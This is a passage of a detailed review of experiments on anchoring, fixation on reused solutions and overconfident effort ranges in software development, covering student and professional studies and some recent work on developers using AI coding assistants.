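Experiments 1 and 2 used about 300 bachelor's students in three groups. Group A estimated four requirements, group B estimated the same four plus a fifth, and group C saw all five but was told that the fifth should not be implemented, so groups A and C had the same work to estimate. Experiment 3 doubled the number of requirements and used 60 master's students. In experiment 4, 75 practitioners at two telecommunications companies estimated real requirements that colleagues were about to implement.

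| Participants | A: shorter list | B: longer list, all included | C: longer list, part excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students, with the data of an earlier experiment | 4.4 weeks | 5.9 weeks | 9.4 weeks |
| Master's students | 4.9 weeks | 7.9 weeks | 10.8 weeks |
| Practitioners | 4.6 weeks | 6.7 weeks | 8.3 weeks |

Group C gave the highest estimates every time, although it had less work to estimate than group B. Among the bachelor's students, the difference between B and C was about 1.9 standard deviations, more than twice the average anchoring effect in psychology. Gren and Berntsson Svensson acknowledge that some students may have misunderstood the instruction. That explanation is less convincing for practitioners who handle such lists at work. The practitioners' colleagues later needed 3.5 weeks for the shorter list, less than half of group C's estimate.

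In experiments 5 and 6, five teams with 27 members estimated their own upcoming work. In experiment 5, the members worked individually. Their estimates were within 3% of the actual effort on average when their lists contained no obsolete requirements, and 10% to 40% too high when the lists did. For experiment 6, contacts at the companies marked some entries in the teams' real backlogs as obsolete without telling the teams that the study was still running. The teams reportedly overestimated by 22% to 63% in ten of the eleven work periods with obsolete entries. They were surprised to finish early and could not say why.

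These last two experiments are closest to ordinary work but have weaker designs. The contacts chose which entries to mark and when, with no random assignment. One team overestimated by 46% in a period with no obsolete requirements. In another period, the published hours (589 estimated and 590 used) do not match the published overestimate of 47%.

### Which of these effects are anchoring?

The clearest case is the sequence effect, in which an estimate for one task ends up closer to the estimate made just before it. Estimators supply the anchor themselves, as Tversky and Kahneman's students did in the multiplication task. However, the tasks being estimated differ in content as well as in hours, so the earlier number may not be the only cause.

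The effect of the request format is at least partly anchoring, because the format introduces a number and a longer time slot led to higher estimates. The index of 1.7 suggests that an assumed pace also affects estimates. In relative comparisons, people tend to see two tasks as more alike than they are, which resembles anchoring, but the effect of the direction of comparison is separate.

The effects of specification length and irrelevant text are related to anchoring but are not examples of it. Seven pages is not a possible answer to a question about hours, so it gives the estimate no value to move towards. Readers seem to treat longer text as a sign of more work. The "minor extension" label is an anchor only if the term covers ideas as well as numbers.

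The effect of obsolete requirements is the hardest to classify. An estimator who started from the whole list and subtracted too little for the excluded part would give an estimate between those of groups A and B, but group C's estimates were higher than both. Gren and Berntsson Svensson suggest an explanation they call speculative, that anchoring combines with another process in which estimators see a list with cancelled items as typical of a project that will keep changing.

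### Three explanations of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman explain anchoring as **insufficient adjustment**, in which people start from the anchor, move towards a better answer and stop too early. If this is right, estimates should fall between the anchor and what people would otherwise have said, and people with more time or a stronger reason to be accurate should move further from the anchor. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik apply this to their first-week question, suggesting that developers may start from all the requirements, remove too few to fit the week, and then use the resulting pace to estimate everything else.

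**Selective recall** attributes anchoring to what a developer remembers. When considering whether a system could take 30 hours, a developer thinks of projects that went quickly and still has them in mind when making the estimate. This would explain why estimates shift toward numbers that people reject, such as Løhre and Jørgensen's anchor of 1,000 hours. It also implies that estimates can shift without anyone stating a number. A large previous task could have the same effect by drawing attention to testing and quality, which Grimstad and Jørgensen suggest as a possible explanation for their sequence effect.

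The remaining explanation is that people treat the number as a message from the speaker. They assume that others mention things for a reason, so they read a customer's figure or an odd question as a clue to the size of the job. If so, the effect should shrink when the speaker clearly knows little about the job and disappear when there is no speaker.

| Finding | Insufficient adjustment | Selective recall | Message from the speaker |
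|---|---|---|---|
| Figures from customers and managers who know little still shift estimates | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| An estimator's own previous estimate shifts the next one | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| "Minor extension" lowers estimates | Does not apply | Fits | Fits |
| The same text on more pages raises estimates | Does not apply | Possible | Possible |
| Asking for percentages reverses the comparison effect | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |
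| Excluding a requirement gives higher estimates than including it | Does not fit | Possible | Possible |

Sources described as ignorant still influenced estimates in Jørgensen and Sjøberg's experiment and in Aranda's, which counts against the message explanation. But neither experiment compared these sources with a competent one, so the disclaimers may have removed part of the effect.

Insufficient adjustment doesn't easily explain why paying people for accuracy didn't weaken the wheel-of-fortune effect, or why the chance of a gift card didn't weaken the comparison effect. Selective recall explains more of the findings than either alternative, partly because almost any shift in an estimate is compatible with some remembered project. However, none of these experiments recorded what the developers remembered.

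Asking estimators what shifted their estimates would probably not reveal the cause. In Jørgensen's *The "Magic Step" of Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation*, seven teams at a consultancy each estimated two projects on video. In about 80% of the exchanges in which they arrived at a number, nobody described how. Half of those exchanges were negotiations, in which team members adjusted a figure until both sides could accept it. About 60% of the written accounts from 52 other projects also did not explain how the estimators arrived at a number.

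### Self-image and the wish to please

Jørgensen and Grimstad looked for social causes by giving their 374 developers a questionnaire about how they saw themselves. It included statements such as "It is important for me to maintain harmony within my group". People who agree with many of these statements have an interdependent self-image, meaning they define themselves largely through their relationships with others. Jørgensen and Grimstad split the developers at the middle score and compared the two halves.

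| Median estimate (work-hours) | "Minor extension" | "New functionality" | No irrelevant text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More interdependent | 70 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Less interdependent | 120 | 120 | 80 | 80 |

Judging by the medians, the label and the irrelevant text affected only the more interdependent half. But on the question about lines of code, the numerical anchor affected both halves about equally.

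Jørgensen and Grimstad suggest that the halves may differ because more interdependent people search harder for indirect meanings, find it harder to ignore context, or want to give the client a welcome answer. A wish to please would also explain why their estimates were generally lower, but not, by itself, why irrelevant text raised them, since a client is unlikely to welcome a higher estimate.

The pattern suggests that wording affects estimates partly through social influence and that numerical anchors work in some other way. But the lines-of-code question was about a finished project, so developers had no client to please and little reason to look for a hidden message. A customer's expected number of hours might well affect interdependent people more. The researchers also ran more than 100 statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests, and they measured self-image instead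 of varying it, so its link with the effect of wording may reflect something else about the developers.

### When following an anchor is reasonable

A competent colleague's estimate is evidence, and a developer who ignored it would usually do worse. Suppose a developer thinks a task will take 60 hours and a colleague independently says 100. If both are equally accurate and neither tends to guess high or low, the best combined estimate is the average, 80 hours. A developer who adopts it has moved halfway to the colleague's figure, an anchoring index of 0.5, without making an error. If the colleague's typical error is twice as large as the developer's, the colleague's estimate should get a weight of only one fifth, and the best combined estimate is 68 hours.

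An index of 0.5 is therefore evidence of bias only when the anchor carries no information. The actual hours spent on a similar finished task are informative, whereas an estimate made five minutes ago for an unrelated system gives the estimator no new information. Specification length is probably a fair clue in ordinary work, where bigger systems tend to need longer documents. It misled Jørgensen's students because the extra pages came only from white space and larger type. Even the phrase "minor extension" can be useful if the client means that light testing is enough. Jørgensen and Grimstad expect misunderstandings mainly when client and developer have different habits of indirect communication, as may happen when a company sends work abroad.

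A colleague's estimate is most useful when the colleague made it independently. One project leader in Jørgensen's recordings seems to have understood this and asked the developer to estimate first, explaining with a laugh, "If I say what I think, you will only think the same".

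## Does anchoring appear in programming, design and review?

Randomised experiments have found anchoring effects both when people judge code and when they start from existing work. A number shown with a piece of code shifts people's ratings of how hard the code is to understand, and students who start from an almost suitable database query often keep the parts that make it wrong. There is little evidence that such a number changes how well people understand the code, or that earlier comments mislead code reviewers.

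### An invented score next to the code

Some programming tools display a score for how difficult code is to understand, but researchers have validated few of these scores. Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2021), in *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, tested whether such a score influences the people who see it. Their analysis covers 43 master's students in Germany. Each student read three short Java methods from open-source projects, each shown with an invented score from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). One group saw a score of 4 for all three methods, and the other saw 8.

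For each method, the students worked out what it would return for five inputs and what it should return according to its documentation. The researchers had warned them about possible bugs, so they could not simply trust the documentation. The students then rated the method's difficulty on the same scale as the score.

The group that saw 4 gave an average rating of 5.1, and the group that saw 8 gave an average of 6.9. The anchoring index was therefore 0.45, close to the 0.49 that Jacowitz and Kahneman found for general estimation questions. Cohen's d was −1.29 (95% confidence interval −1.97 to −0.61), negative only because the researchers subtracted the higher average from the lower one.

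The score had no visible effect on understanding. Both groups averaged 0.37 on a measure from 0 to 1 that combined speed and correct answers. But with only 43 people, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to 0.6 standard deviations, so the score could still have had a moderate effect in either direction.

Ratings may have changed, even though understanding did not, because students treated the score as evidence of difficulty. They had some reason to trust it. The instructor had introduced it with an easy example scored 1 and a hard one scored 9, and told anyone who asked that experts had developed it. A student hesitating between 5 and 7 could sensibly use it to decide. The score may also have changed how students used the scale. Someone who finds a method moderately hard and sees an 8 beside it may conclude that moderately hard code belongs near 8, and rate the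 method higher without finding it any harder. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also had no group without a score, so it doesn't show whether the 4 or the 8 had more influence.

### A score in the instructions

Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022), in *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, used a less prominent anchor and added a control group. Their online experiment had 256 participants: 206 students and 50 professionals (including six researchers). Before seeing any code, some participants read that an expert system had rated its difficulty as 3 out of 10, others read that the rating was 8, and the control group read nothing about a rating. Each participant then rated one method from 1 to 10, either an easy one that checked whether a text contained both upper-case and lower-case letters or a hard one that found the longest palindrome in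 a text.

| Average rating (number of people) | Told "3" | No score | Told "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy code, students | 2.6 (25) | 4.0 (35) | 3.3 (32) |
| Easy code, professionals | 2.9 (9) | 3.3 (10) | 1.0 (2) |
| Hard code, students | 4.7 (33) | 5.3 (32) | 6.2 (49) |
| Hard code, professionals | 6.0 (5) | 5.6 (10) | 6.9 (14) |

Across all participants, the anchor had an effect, but a smaller one than the actual difficulty of the code. The standardised regression coefficient was 0.165 for the anchor (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.27) and 0.418 for difficulty.

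The effect is clearest among students who read the hard code, whose averages and standard deviations imply a d of about 0.8 between the two anchored groups. With the easy code, students who saw no score gave the highest average rating, which doesn't fit a simple pull towards 3 or 8. Wyrich and colleagues found no significant difference in the anchor's effect between easy and hard code, but they suspect that code has to be complex enough to keep ratings from bunching at the low end.

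They also conclude that the anchor affected students and professionals equally. The evidence for this is thin, because only 14 professionals saw the anchor of 3 and 16 saw the anchor of 8. A sample this small could easily miss a real difference between professionals and students.

The 2022 paper also quotes the d of −1.29, but as the result of the earlier experiment with 43 students. The later experiment measured only ratings, so all the evidence on actual understanding comes from the earlier one.

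Both experiments matter for research methods, since many studies ask people to rate how well they understood some code. If a researcher tests a new difficulty score by asking developers whether they agree with it, seeing the score influences their answers.

### Database queries that almost fit

An anchor can also be a piece of code. Allen and Parsons (2006), in *A Little Help can Be A Bad Thing*, studied 157 students from database courses at six American universities. In the main part of the experiment, the students answered eight requests for information by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from databases. Four of the requests came with two sample queries, which the instructions attributed to a competent employee. The researchers chose at random which requests had samples, so they could compare each student's work with and without them.

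The samples answered similar questions but needed several changes. One request was for the number of times professors had employed students from Arizona. Its samples looked up the highest wage among students from Alaska and also used a table of students' work experience. To adapt a sample, a student had to count jobs instead of finding the highest wage, replace Alaska with Arizona and remove the extra table. If the table stayed in, the query would still return a number, but the number would be wrong. A job would count three times if the student who held it had three entries in the table, and would not count at all if the student had none.

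Students answered 44.3% of requests correctly without samples and 21.5% with them, but their confidence hardly differed, at 3.55 and 3.53 on a five-point scale. The samples reduced the time taken by about 40%.

Students made 85% of the necessary changes to surface details, such as the name of a state, but only 31% of the changes to how the query joined tables. Knowing the subject helped a little with the joins, since students corrected 35% of them in a database about a university and 28% in a genetics database with the same structure.

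Allen and Parsons (2010) report the same number of participants and the same design in *Is Query Reuse Potentially Harmful?*, so this journal article is probably a fuller account of the same experiment, not a replication.

Allen and Parsons deliberately chose samples that were close to the right answer but wrong, so their result does not show that reusing queries does harm on average. A programmer who finds a query that needs only a new date may well gain from reusing it. The participants were also beginners who got more than half of the requests wrong even without samples. Some may have knowingly sacrificed accuracy for speed, because they were working for course credit and in some cases only had to reach a set level.

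### Reused designs and earlier review comments

Parsons and Saunders (2004), in *Cognitive heuristics in software engineering*, had already studied reuse in two other tasks. In one, programmers and students reused object classes, which are ready-made building blocks of a program. In the other, a separate group of students worked on a database design. The researchers checked whether participants copied errors from the original, failed to add required functions that it lacked, or kept functions that nobody had requested.

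They found strong evidence that people kept unrequested functions, but only some evidence that they copied errors or left out required functions. Keeping unrequested functions is also the least certain of these to be a mistake, because users may find the additional functions useful, as Allen and Parsons point out. Concern about anchoring in design has also led researchers to try remedies, including a workshop on architecture decisions by Borowa and colleagues.

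In code review, developers check a colleague's change before it becomes part of the product, and they can usually see earlier reviewers' comments. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested with 85 developers whether a visible comment about one bug affects which bugs the next reviewer finds. Seeing the comment made reviewers more likely to find another bug of the same type, but only if it was a type reviewers do not normally look for. It did not make them less likely to find other bugs.

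### Should one word cover both effects?

Software researchers use "anchoring" both for ratings that move towards a number and for queries that keep unsuitable parts of a sample query. One argument for using the same word is that both might have the same cause. In an article reporting five experiments, Chapman and Johnson suggest that an anchor brings to mind the features it shares with the thing being judged and makes the differences harder to think of. A sample query could similarly draw attention to the tables that the new request also needs and away from the table it doesn't need.

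Insufficient adjustment is a less convincing common cause. It describes query editing almost literally, since the student starts with the sample, changes some of it and stops too early. But researchers disagree about whether people do anything similar with numbers, and *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that they adjust from an anchor in one direction.

Developers who considered an anchor of 1,000 hours could see that it was far too high, but their estimates still rose. The students with sample queries, by contrast, usually replaced the parts that were plainly wrong, such as the name of the state. What they left in was mostly structure that they may never have checked. A test or a careful reader can find an unsuitable join, but a difficulty rating of 7 that would otherwise have been 5 contains no specific mistake to find.

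It is clearer to call the effect of an initial number on an estimate "numerical anchoring" and the effect of an initial solution on later work "fixation on a solution". Evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other, and an anchoring index cannot describe a query, because a query has no position on a scale. Using "anchoring" for both is harmless if the word means only that a starting point influenced the result.

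### Counting biases at work

Fixation on a solution was also the most common bias in a field study of developers at work. Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale from the Trenches*, observed ten developers at an American startup for up to an hour each while they did their normal work and thought aloud. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,084 actions, such as reading a file or running a program, and labelled 953 of them (45.72%) as showing at least one of ten groups of biases. Fixation, the largest group, included anchoring and appeared in 477 actions. One developer tried five versions of a query before noticing that his programming environment had stopped working.

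Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, used a similar method with seven students and seven professionals, who worked on their own projects with language models such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The researchers labelled 983 of 2,013 actions (48.8%) as biased.

The 45.72% and 48.8% figures come from different people and tasks, so the difference between them does not establish an increase. The 48.8% is also based on a new list of 15 categories written for work with language models. With the categories from 2020, the figure was 47.1%.

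Neither percentage shows that an anchor caused anything. That would require a randomly assigned comparison group without the anchor. A developer who keeps editing a query may be attached to a first idea or may be sensibly testing the most likely explanation for an error, and the two can look identical on a recording. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that they could not identify how many actions the developers would have taken without bias.

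The coders also worked from complete recordings, so they could know how each action had turned out. One of the paper's examples of optimism is a developer who was proud of some new code that then produced an error. The coders might not have labelled this pride as a bias if the code had worked.

This is a problem for the study's main result, that developers later undid, repeated or discarded 80% of the biased actions but only 31% of the others. If coders were more likely to label an action biased because it had failed, part of that difference comes from the labelling. The researchers settled the labels through discussion and don't report how often coders working independently would have agreed.

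When Zhou and colleagues applied the same categories, the association nearly disappeared. Developers reversed 27% of the biased actions and 23% of the others (p = 0.058). The use of language models might explain the change, but so might different coders or different tasks.

Zhou and colleagues also found more bias in actions that involved a language model (56%) than in other actions (44%). But the developers chose when to consult a model. If they did so mainly when they were stuck or in a hurry, those conditions could explain the difference.

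### AI suggestions as anchors

One incident from these sessions looks like fixation on an AI suggestion. A developer accepted Copilot's proposal for restructuring a function, hit an error and then realised the approach was wrong, remarking that the suggestion "kinda threw me off". Zhou and colleagues coded this as a memory bias, which shows how uncertain such labels can be. Nobody can tell from the recording whether the developer would have made the same mistake without Copilot.

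An experiment could test for anchoring by giving developers the same task and randomly assigning them a correct suggestion, a flawed one or none. If two groups received different flawed suggestions, researchers could also check whether each group's errors matched the suggestion it saw. A brief search for such experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none, but it was too limited to rule them out. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tests misleading cues in code evaluation, such as a confident but flawed justification, but its judges are language models rather than people.

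The closest evidence on people is still the query experiment, in which Allen and Parsons gave students working code from a supposedly competent source. However, that code answered a different question from the one the students were given, while an AI tool writes its suggestion for the request at hand. Developers who accept an AI suggestion will therefore be right more often than those students were, so the drop from 44.3% to 21.5% should not serve as an estimate of how AI suggestions affect accuracy.

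## How often does the actual effort fall inside the range developers give?

The actual effort falls inside the range less often than developers expect. In studies that compared many ranges with the hours actually worked, ranges given with 90% or 98% confidence usually contained the actual effort about 60% to 70% of the time. Ranges from the few industrial projects with usable records contained it less often. Researchers agree more on this shortfall than on its cause. Developers may be too sure of themselves, or they may ignore the percentage in the question or give the kind of range that managers like to hear.

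### Students and their own programs

Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, ran two experiments in which advanced programming students estimated how long specific projects would take them. Jørgensen and colleagues summarise the result as a hit rate of about 60% for 98% intervals. Connolly and Dean's abstract gives a slightly lower rate, with almost half of the actual times falling outside the intervals, although the students expected only 2% to do so. The best guesses were sometimes too low and sometimes too high, so the main problem was overly narrow intervals rather than optimism.

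The actual effort fell inside the range more often, about 70% of the time, when the students explicitly considered their minimum and maximum. Jørgensen and colleagues attribute this partly to training, but general training in estimation made no difference to the width of the ranges. The improvement came from a procedure that led students to set wide ranges.

### Three industrial projects and thirteen student projects

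Connolly and Dean's tasks each took less than a week. Jørgensen and colleagues tested whether larger projects had the same problem by comparing ranges with outcomes for 49 activities in three industrial projects, which took about 400, 500 and 1,800 work-hours. They also compared students' 90% intervals with outcomes for 195 activities in 13 student projects, which took 260 hours on average.

The hit rates in the industrial projects were 33%, 44% and 21%. The student projects averaged 62%, and only three of the 13 had a hit rate above 75%.

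The industrial teams estimated their total effort quite well, with errors of 15%, 6% and 13%. Some activities took more effort than the estimated maximum and others less than the minimum, but these misses largely cancelled out, so they barely showed in the totals.

The industrial developers gave a minimum and a maximum that they thought the actual effort was very unlikely to fall outside, without being given a confidence level. We therefore can't say exactly how far their hit rates fell short, but the actual effort fell outside the range in two activities out of three, which is too often for any sensible meaning of "very unlikely".

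A more serious problem is that the researchers had to rearrange some logged hours to fit the estimated activities. If ten hours of testing were recorded under design, design could seem to exceed its maximum and testing to fall below its minimum, while the total stayed the same. These projects show that pattern, so misplaced hours may account for some of the misses.

The students probably did better because their ranges were wider, with a mean relative width of 1.1 compared with 0.5 in industry. They had learned about overconfidence in their course, and Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that nobody expected narrow ranges from beginners. But the students also worked on different projects and usually agreed on their ranges as a team, so the comparison doesn't show that they were better judges of uncertainty than professionals.

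The width of a range did not indicate how risky the activity was in either group. In the industrial projects, the median relative width was 0.51 for ranges that contained the actual effort and 0.54 for ranges that missed it. For the students, the medians were 1.05 and 1.14. The ranges in one industrial project had an average width of 0.35 and would have needed a width of about 3.0 to contain 90% of the outcomes.

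### Twenty professionals and one outcome

In their next study, Jørgensen and colleagues paid a Norwegian e-commerce development company for the time of 20 professionals. They worked in five teams, each with an engagement manager (who handled contracts and customers), a project manager, a user interaction designer and a software developer. They read the specification of a project their company had completed but they did not know. Each person estimated the total effort and gave a 90% interval, and then each team agreed on a joint estimate and interval.

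The company originally estimated 1,240 hours for the project but used about 2,400. All 20 individual estimates were below 2,400 hours. Two of the 20 individual intervals and two of the five team intervals contained the actual effort.

| Who estimated | Mean estimate (work-hours) | Mean relative width | Intervals containing 2,400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement managers | 1,487 | 0.9 | 2 of 5 |
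| User interaction designers | 1,204 | 0.6 | 0 of 5 |
| Project managers | 996 | 0.3 | 0 of 5 |
| Software developers | 665 | 0.7 | 0 of 5 |
| Teams, after discussion | 1,548 | 0.6 | 2 of 5 |

The widths in the table are recalculated from the published intervals because the paper's averages by role do not fit its overall average of 0.6. Jørgensen and colleagues write that technical knowledge made people more confident without making them more accurate. With the recalculated widths, this conclusion fits the project managers, one of whom was 90% sure of needing between 268 and 332 hours, but not the developers. Relative to their estimates, the developers' ranges were about as wide as other people's, and they missed mainly because their best guesses were too low.

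Those low guesses may come from the way technical staff estimate. The developers broke the project into detailed parts, and it is easy to forget some parts when estimating this way. People in less technical roles thought in larger units, which include the forgotten work. The teams' ranges were no wider than the individual ones, so discussion helped by raising their best guesses. The two teams whose ranges included the actual effort were also the ones whose engagement managers had given ranges that included it before the discussion.

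The 10% hit rate is weaker evidence than it would be from 20 independent tests, because all 20 intervals were compared with the actual effort on the same project. If 20 perfectly calibrated people had the same information and gave the same 90% range, all of them would be right on nine projects out of ten and all would be wrong on the tenth. The 2,400-hour project could have been that tenth one, although its leader recalled no exceptional problems.

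No number of hours lies inside more than 11 of the 20 published individual intervals, so at least nine people would have missed however many hours the project had taken. Bad luck with one project therefore cannot explain that many misses. The five team intervals all contain 1,400 hours, so every team would have been right if the project had taken that long. The teams' poor result therefore depends on this one outcome, and shared optimism or an unlucky project could explain it as well as overprecision could.

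A later study by Jørgensen improved on this by using two completed projects instead of one, though two is still very few. Seven teams estimated both projects, and 43% of their 14 intervals contained the actual effort, according to Jørgensen and Moløkken in *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*.

### Thirty outcomes for each estimator

In the experiment reported in *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates* (Jørgensen, 2019), fourteen professionals estimated the same 30 maintenance tasks, which a Norwegian telecom company had already completed, and gave a 90% interval for each. This is the best evidence on professionals because each person's stated confidence can be checked against many outcomes, and the paper reports the results person by person.

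The 14 developers' ranges contained the actual effort 66% of the time on average. All 14 fell short of 90%, with individual hit rates from 10% to 87%. The developer with the lowest hit rate gave ranges whose width averaged a fifth of their midpoint, despite learning the actual effort after every task. The other 13 had an average hit rate of about 70%.

These figures avoid most of the weaknesses of the earlier studies, because the confidence level was explicit and the outcomes varied. But the professionals were estimating tasks that strangers in another organisation had done. Not knowing how fast those people worked was a reason to give wide ranges. It may also have made it hard to judge how wide the ranges should be.

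| Who gave the ranges | Confidence level | Outcomes | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming students, own tasks | 98% | Many small tasks | about 60% |
| Students, 13 projects | 90% | 195 activities | 62% |
| Professionals, 3 industrial projects | "Very unlikely" to miss | 49 activities | 21% to 44% |
| 20 professionals, individually | 90% | 1 project | 10% |
| The same 20 professionals, in 5 teams | 90% | 1 project | 40% |
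| 14 professionals, other people's tasks | 90% | 30 tasks | 66% |

### Asking for 50% or for 99%

After conducting interviews, Jørgensen and colleagues suspected that estimators gave little thought to the confidence level. They tested this on 105 students in an introductory programming course, who estimated their own work on a task similar to ones they had solved before. They split the students into four groups and asked each group for estimates at a different confidence level.

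Higher confidence requires a wider range. In a normal distribution (the bell curve), the middle 50% of outcomes span 1.349 standard deviations and the middle 99% span 5.15. If the 50% group's median width of 0.8 was correct, one standard deviation was 0.8 ÷ 1.349 = 0.593 of the estimate, so the 99% group should have given a width of 5.15 × 0.593, or about 3.1.

| Confidence requested | Students | Median relative width given | Standard deviations needed | Relative width needed |
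|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 | 0.8 | 1.35 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 26 | 0.7 | 2.30 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 24 | 0.7 | 3.29 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 27 | 0.7 | 5.15 | 3.1 |

The students gave ranges of almost the same width at every confidence level. If the 50% group's ranges contained the actual effort 50% of the time, the 99% group's ranges would have contained it only about 44% of the time.

The normal curve is only an approximation here, because a range 3.1 times as wide as the estimate and centred on it would begin below zero hours. If taking twice as long as estimated is as likely as taking half as long, a skewed curve fits better. The 99% group would then have needed a range about 4.2 times as wide as the estimate, so the students' ranges were too narrow under either curve.

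However, the students never wrote the program, so the experiment can't show that anyone was overconfident. The 50% group's ranges may instead have been far too wide. If 0.7 was the right width for 99% confidence, that group should have given 0.18. The four groups' answers are inconsistent with each other, but the experiment doesn't show which were wrong. Each student also saw only one confidence level. Jørgensen and colleagues expect that a person asked for both a 50% and a 99% range would make the 99% range wider.

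Professionals behaved much like the students. For *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, Jørgensen hired 62 developers at their normal fees to estimate the effort of building a system that recommends running shoes. Half of them, chosen at random, gave a 98% interval, and the rest gave an 80% interval. The instructions explained the confidence level as the number of times in 100 similar situations that the actual effort would fall inside the range.

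Based on estimation errors from 42 earlier projects and 443 smaller tasks, a 98% range should be about 2.5 times as wide as an 80% range. The median relative widths of the ranges given were 0.44 for 98% and 0.40 for 80%, a ratio of only 1.1 (p = 0.4).

If 0.40 was right for 80% confidence, the other group should have given about 1.0. That difference of 0.6 would have been more than twice the standard deviation within each group, so it would have been easy to detect with 62 people. The experiment could have missed a much smaller effect, since it had only a 49% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The developers may therefore have paid some attention to the percentage, but not nearly enough.

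### Is it overconfidence if people ignore the percentage?

Jørgensen argues that developers more likely give narrow ranges because they ignore the confidence level than because they are overconfident. The argument has some force, because the researcher usually chooses the 90% level in these studies. A developer who answers "100 to 140 hours" when asked for a 90% range may not have thought about what 90% means, or felt that sure.

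Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, ran five experiments on people's ranges, using general-knowledge questions. People gave ranges about as wide for very different confidence levels, whether the instructions used numbers or words. When asked how sure they were of 90% ranges, people could answer 50% or less, and the correct answer fell inside the ranges even less often than that.

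People asked for a 90% range give one they believe has only a 50% chance of containing the actual effort, so they have not done what the researcher asked. They are also overconfident in the ordinary sense, because the actual effort falls inside the range less than 50% of the time. A researcher who compares hit rates only with the requested 90% combines these two gaps.

If people give similar ranges whatever confidence level they are asked for, their ranges should be too narrow at high levels and too wide at low ones. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Budescu and Du, 2007) reports this pattern. Participants' 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right and their 50% ranges were too wide.

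One finding about software fits Jørgensen's explanation less well. In an earlier study that he cites elsewhere, most developers thought the actual effort was at least 60% likely to be within 10% of their estimate, but only 15% of the projects came that close. The developers supplied the probability themselves, so they can't have ignored it. However, professionals who judged the chance that the actual effort would fall between half and double their estimate were close to calibrated on average, so the width of the range in the question seems to matter a great deal.

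The distinction makes little immediate difference to someone planning a project, because the reserve is too small either way. It matters more when choosing a remedy, since telling developers to be less sure of themselves will not help much if their ranges never reflected how sure they were.

### What expertise changes

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested whether expertise reduces overconfidence, using 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Everyone gave 90% intervals for 20 facts about the IT industry, such as IBM's total revenue in 2001, and 20 facts about the university. Each group was expert on one set of questions and inexperienced on the other, so the researchers could separate the effect of knowledge from other differences between the groups, such as age.

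Participants missed about 24 in 40, although the instructions had warned them to expect about four misses. On questions that asked for a percentage, experts had a hit rate of 44% and novices 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Experts' ranges on these questions were centred closer to the truth, which raises the hit rate, but they were also narrower, which lowers it, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. On questions that asked for a quantity, experts' ranges were again closer to the truth but no narrower, and their hit rate was modestly higher, at 43% against 36% for the other group.

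Experts' ranges were therefore more useful but not much more trustworthy, which people seem not to expect. McKenzie and colleagues asked 136 other students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students expected experts to succeed about 75% of the time and novices 48%. Their prediction for novices was nearly right.

None of these questions concerned effort. People who know the industry well may have no practice in estimating IBM's revenue, while a developer who estimates familiar work has more relevant knowledge. The results from the e-commerce company also show how much the task matters. There, the people with the most technical knowledge had the least accurate best guesses, so accuracy could not compensate for any narrowness in their ranges.

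### A range that looks competent

A range that reflects the real uncertainty of software work can be very wide. Shape of Code's blog post *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* (2026) reports that, for tasks that take a few hours, about 66% of human estimates are within a factor of two of the actual time and 95% are within a factor of four. For a task estimated at ten hours, a range of 5 to 20 hours would therefore contain the actual time about two times in three. A 90% range would have to be closer to 2.5 to 40 hours, which has a relative width of 3.75.

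Few developers would want to give a manager a very wide range. One told Jørgensen and colleagues that it "will be interpreted as a total lack of competence". The researchers then asked 37 professionals with project management experience to compare two imaginary developers, who had made the same best guesses for five tasks and claimed 90% confidence in their ranges. The actual effort fell inside three of the five ranges from the developer who kept them narrow, and four of the five from the developer who made them wide.

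Although the managers could see the outcomes, 35 of the 37 preferred the developer who gave narrow ranges, and 29 thought this developer knew more about how to do the tasks. Only 11 thought this developer knew more about the uncertainty, while 17 chose the one who gave wide ranges. The managers apparently saw knowing how to do the tasks as a separate skill from judging their uncertainty, and cared more about the first.

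In another scenario, the two developers gave identical ranges, and the actual effort fell inside them 60% of the time. One developer had claimed 90% confidence and the other 60%. Fifteen managers preferred the overconfident developer and 14 preferred the accurate one. Of the 15, 11 said that the accurate developer knew more about the uncertainty.

Jørgensen and colleagues treat the preference for narrow ranges as an error, but five tasks are weak evidence that a developer's ranges are too narrow. Even a perfectly calibrated developer giving 90% ranges would capture the actual effort in three or fewer of five tasks about 8% of the time. The wide ranges in the first scenario were also about three times as wide in total, yet captured the actual effort for only one more task. A manager could reasonably prefer the narrow ones. Yaniv and Foster, in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*,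 argue that researchers should judge ranges partly by what they communicate to the people who use them. By that standard, one of the wide ranges, "between 5 and 30 hours", is not much help even though it is correct.

The preference in the other scenario is harder to defend, because the ranges were equally informative and the 90% confidence added only a false impression of safety.

A much larger survey found the same preference for narrow ranges. In *The Use of Precision of Software Development Effort Estimates to Communicate Uncertainty*, Jørgensen asked 236 managers and developers in Poland, Romania and Ukraine to compare four developers' estimates for one project.

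| Estimate (work-hours) | Most competent | Least competent | Most accurate if the project took 800 | Most accurate if it took 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 | 6% | 31% | 1% | 9% |
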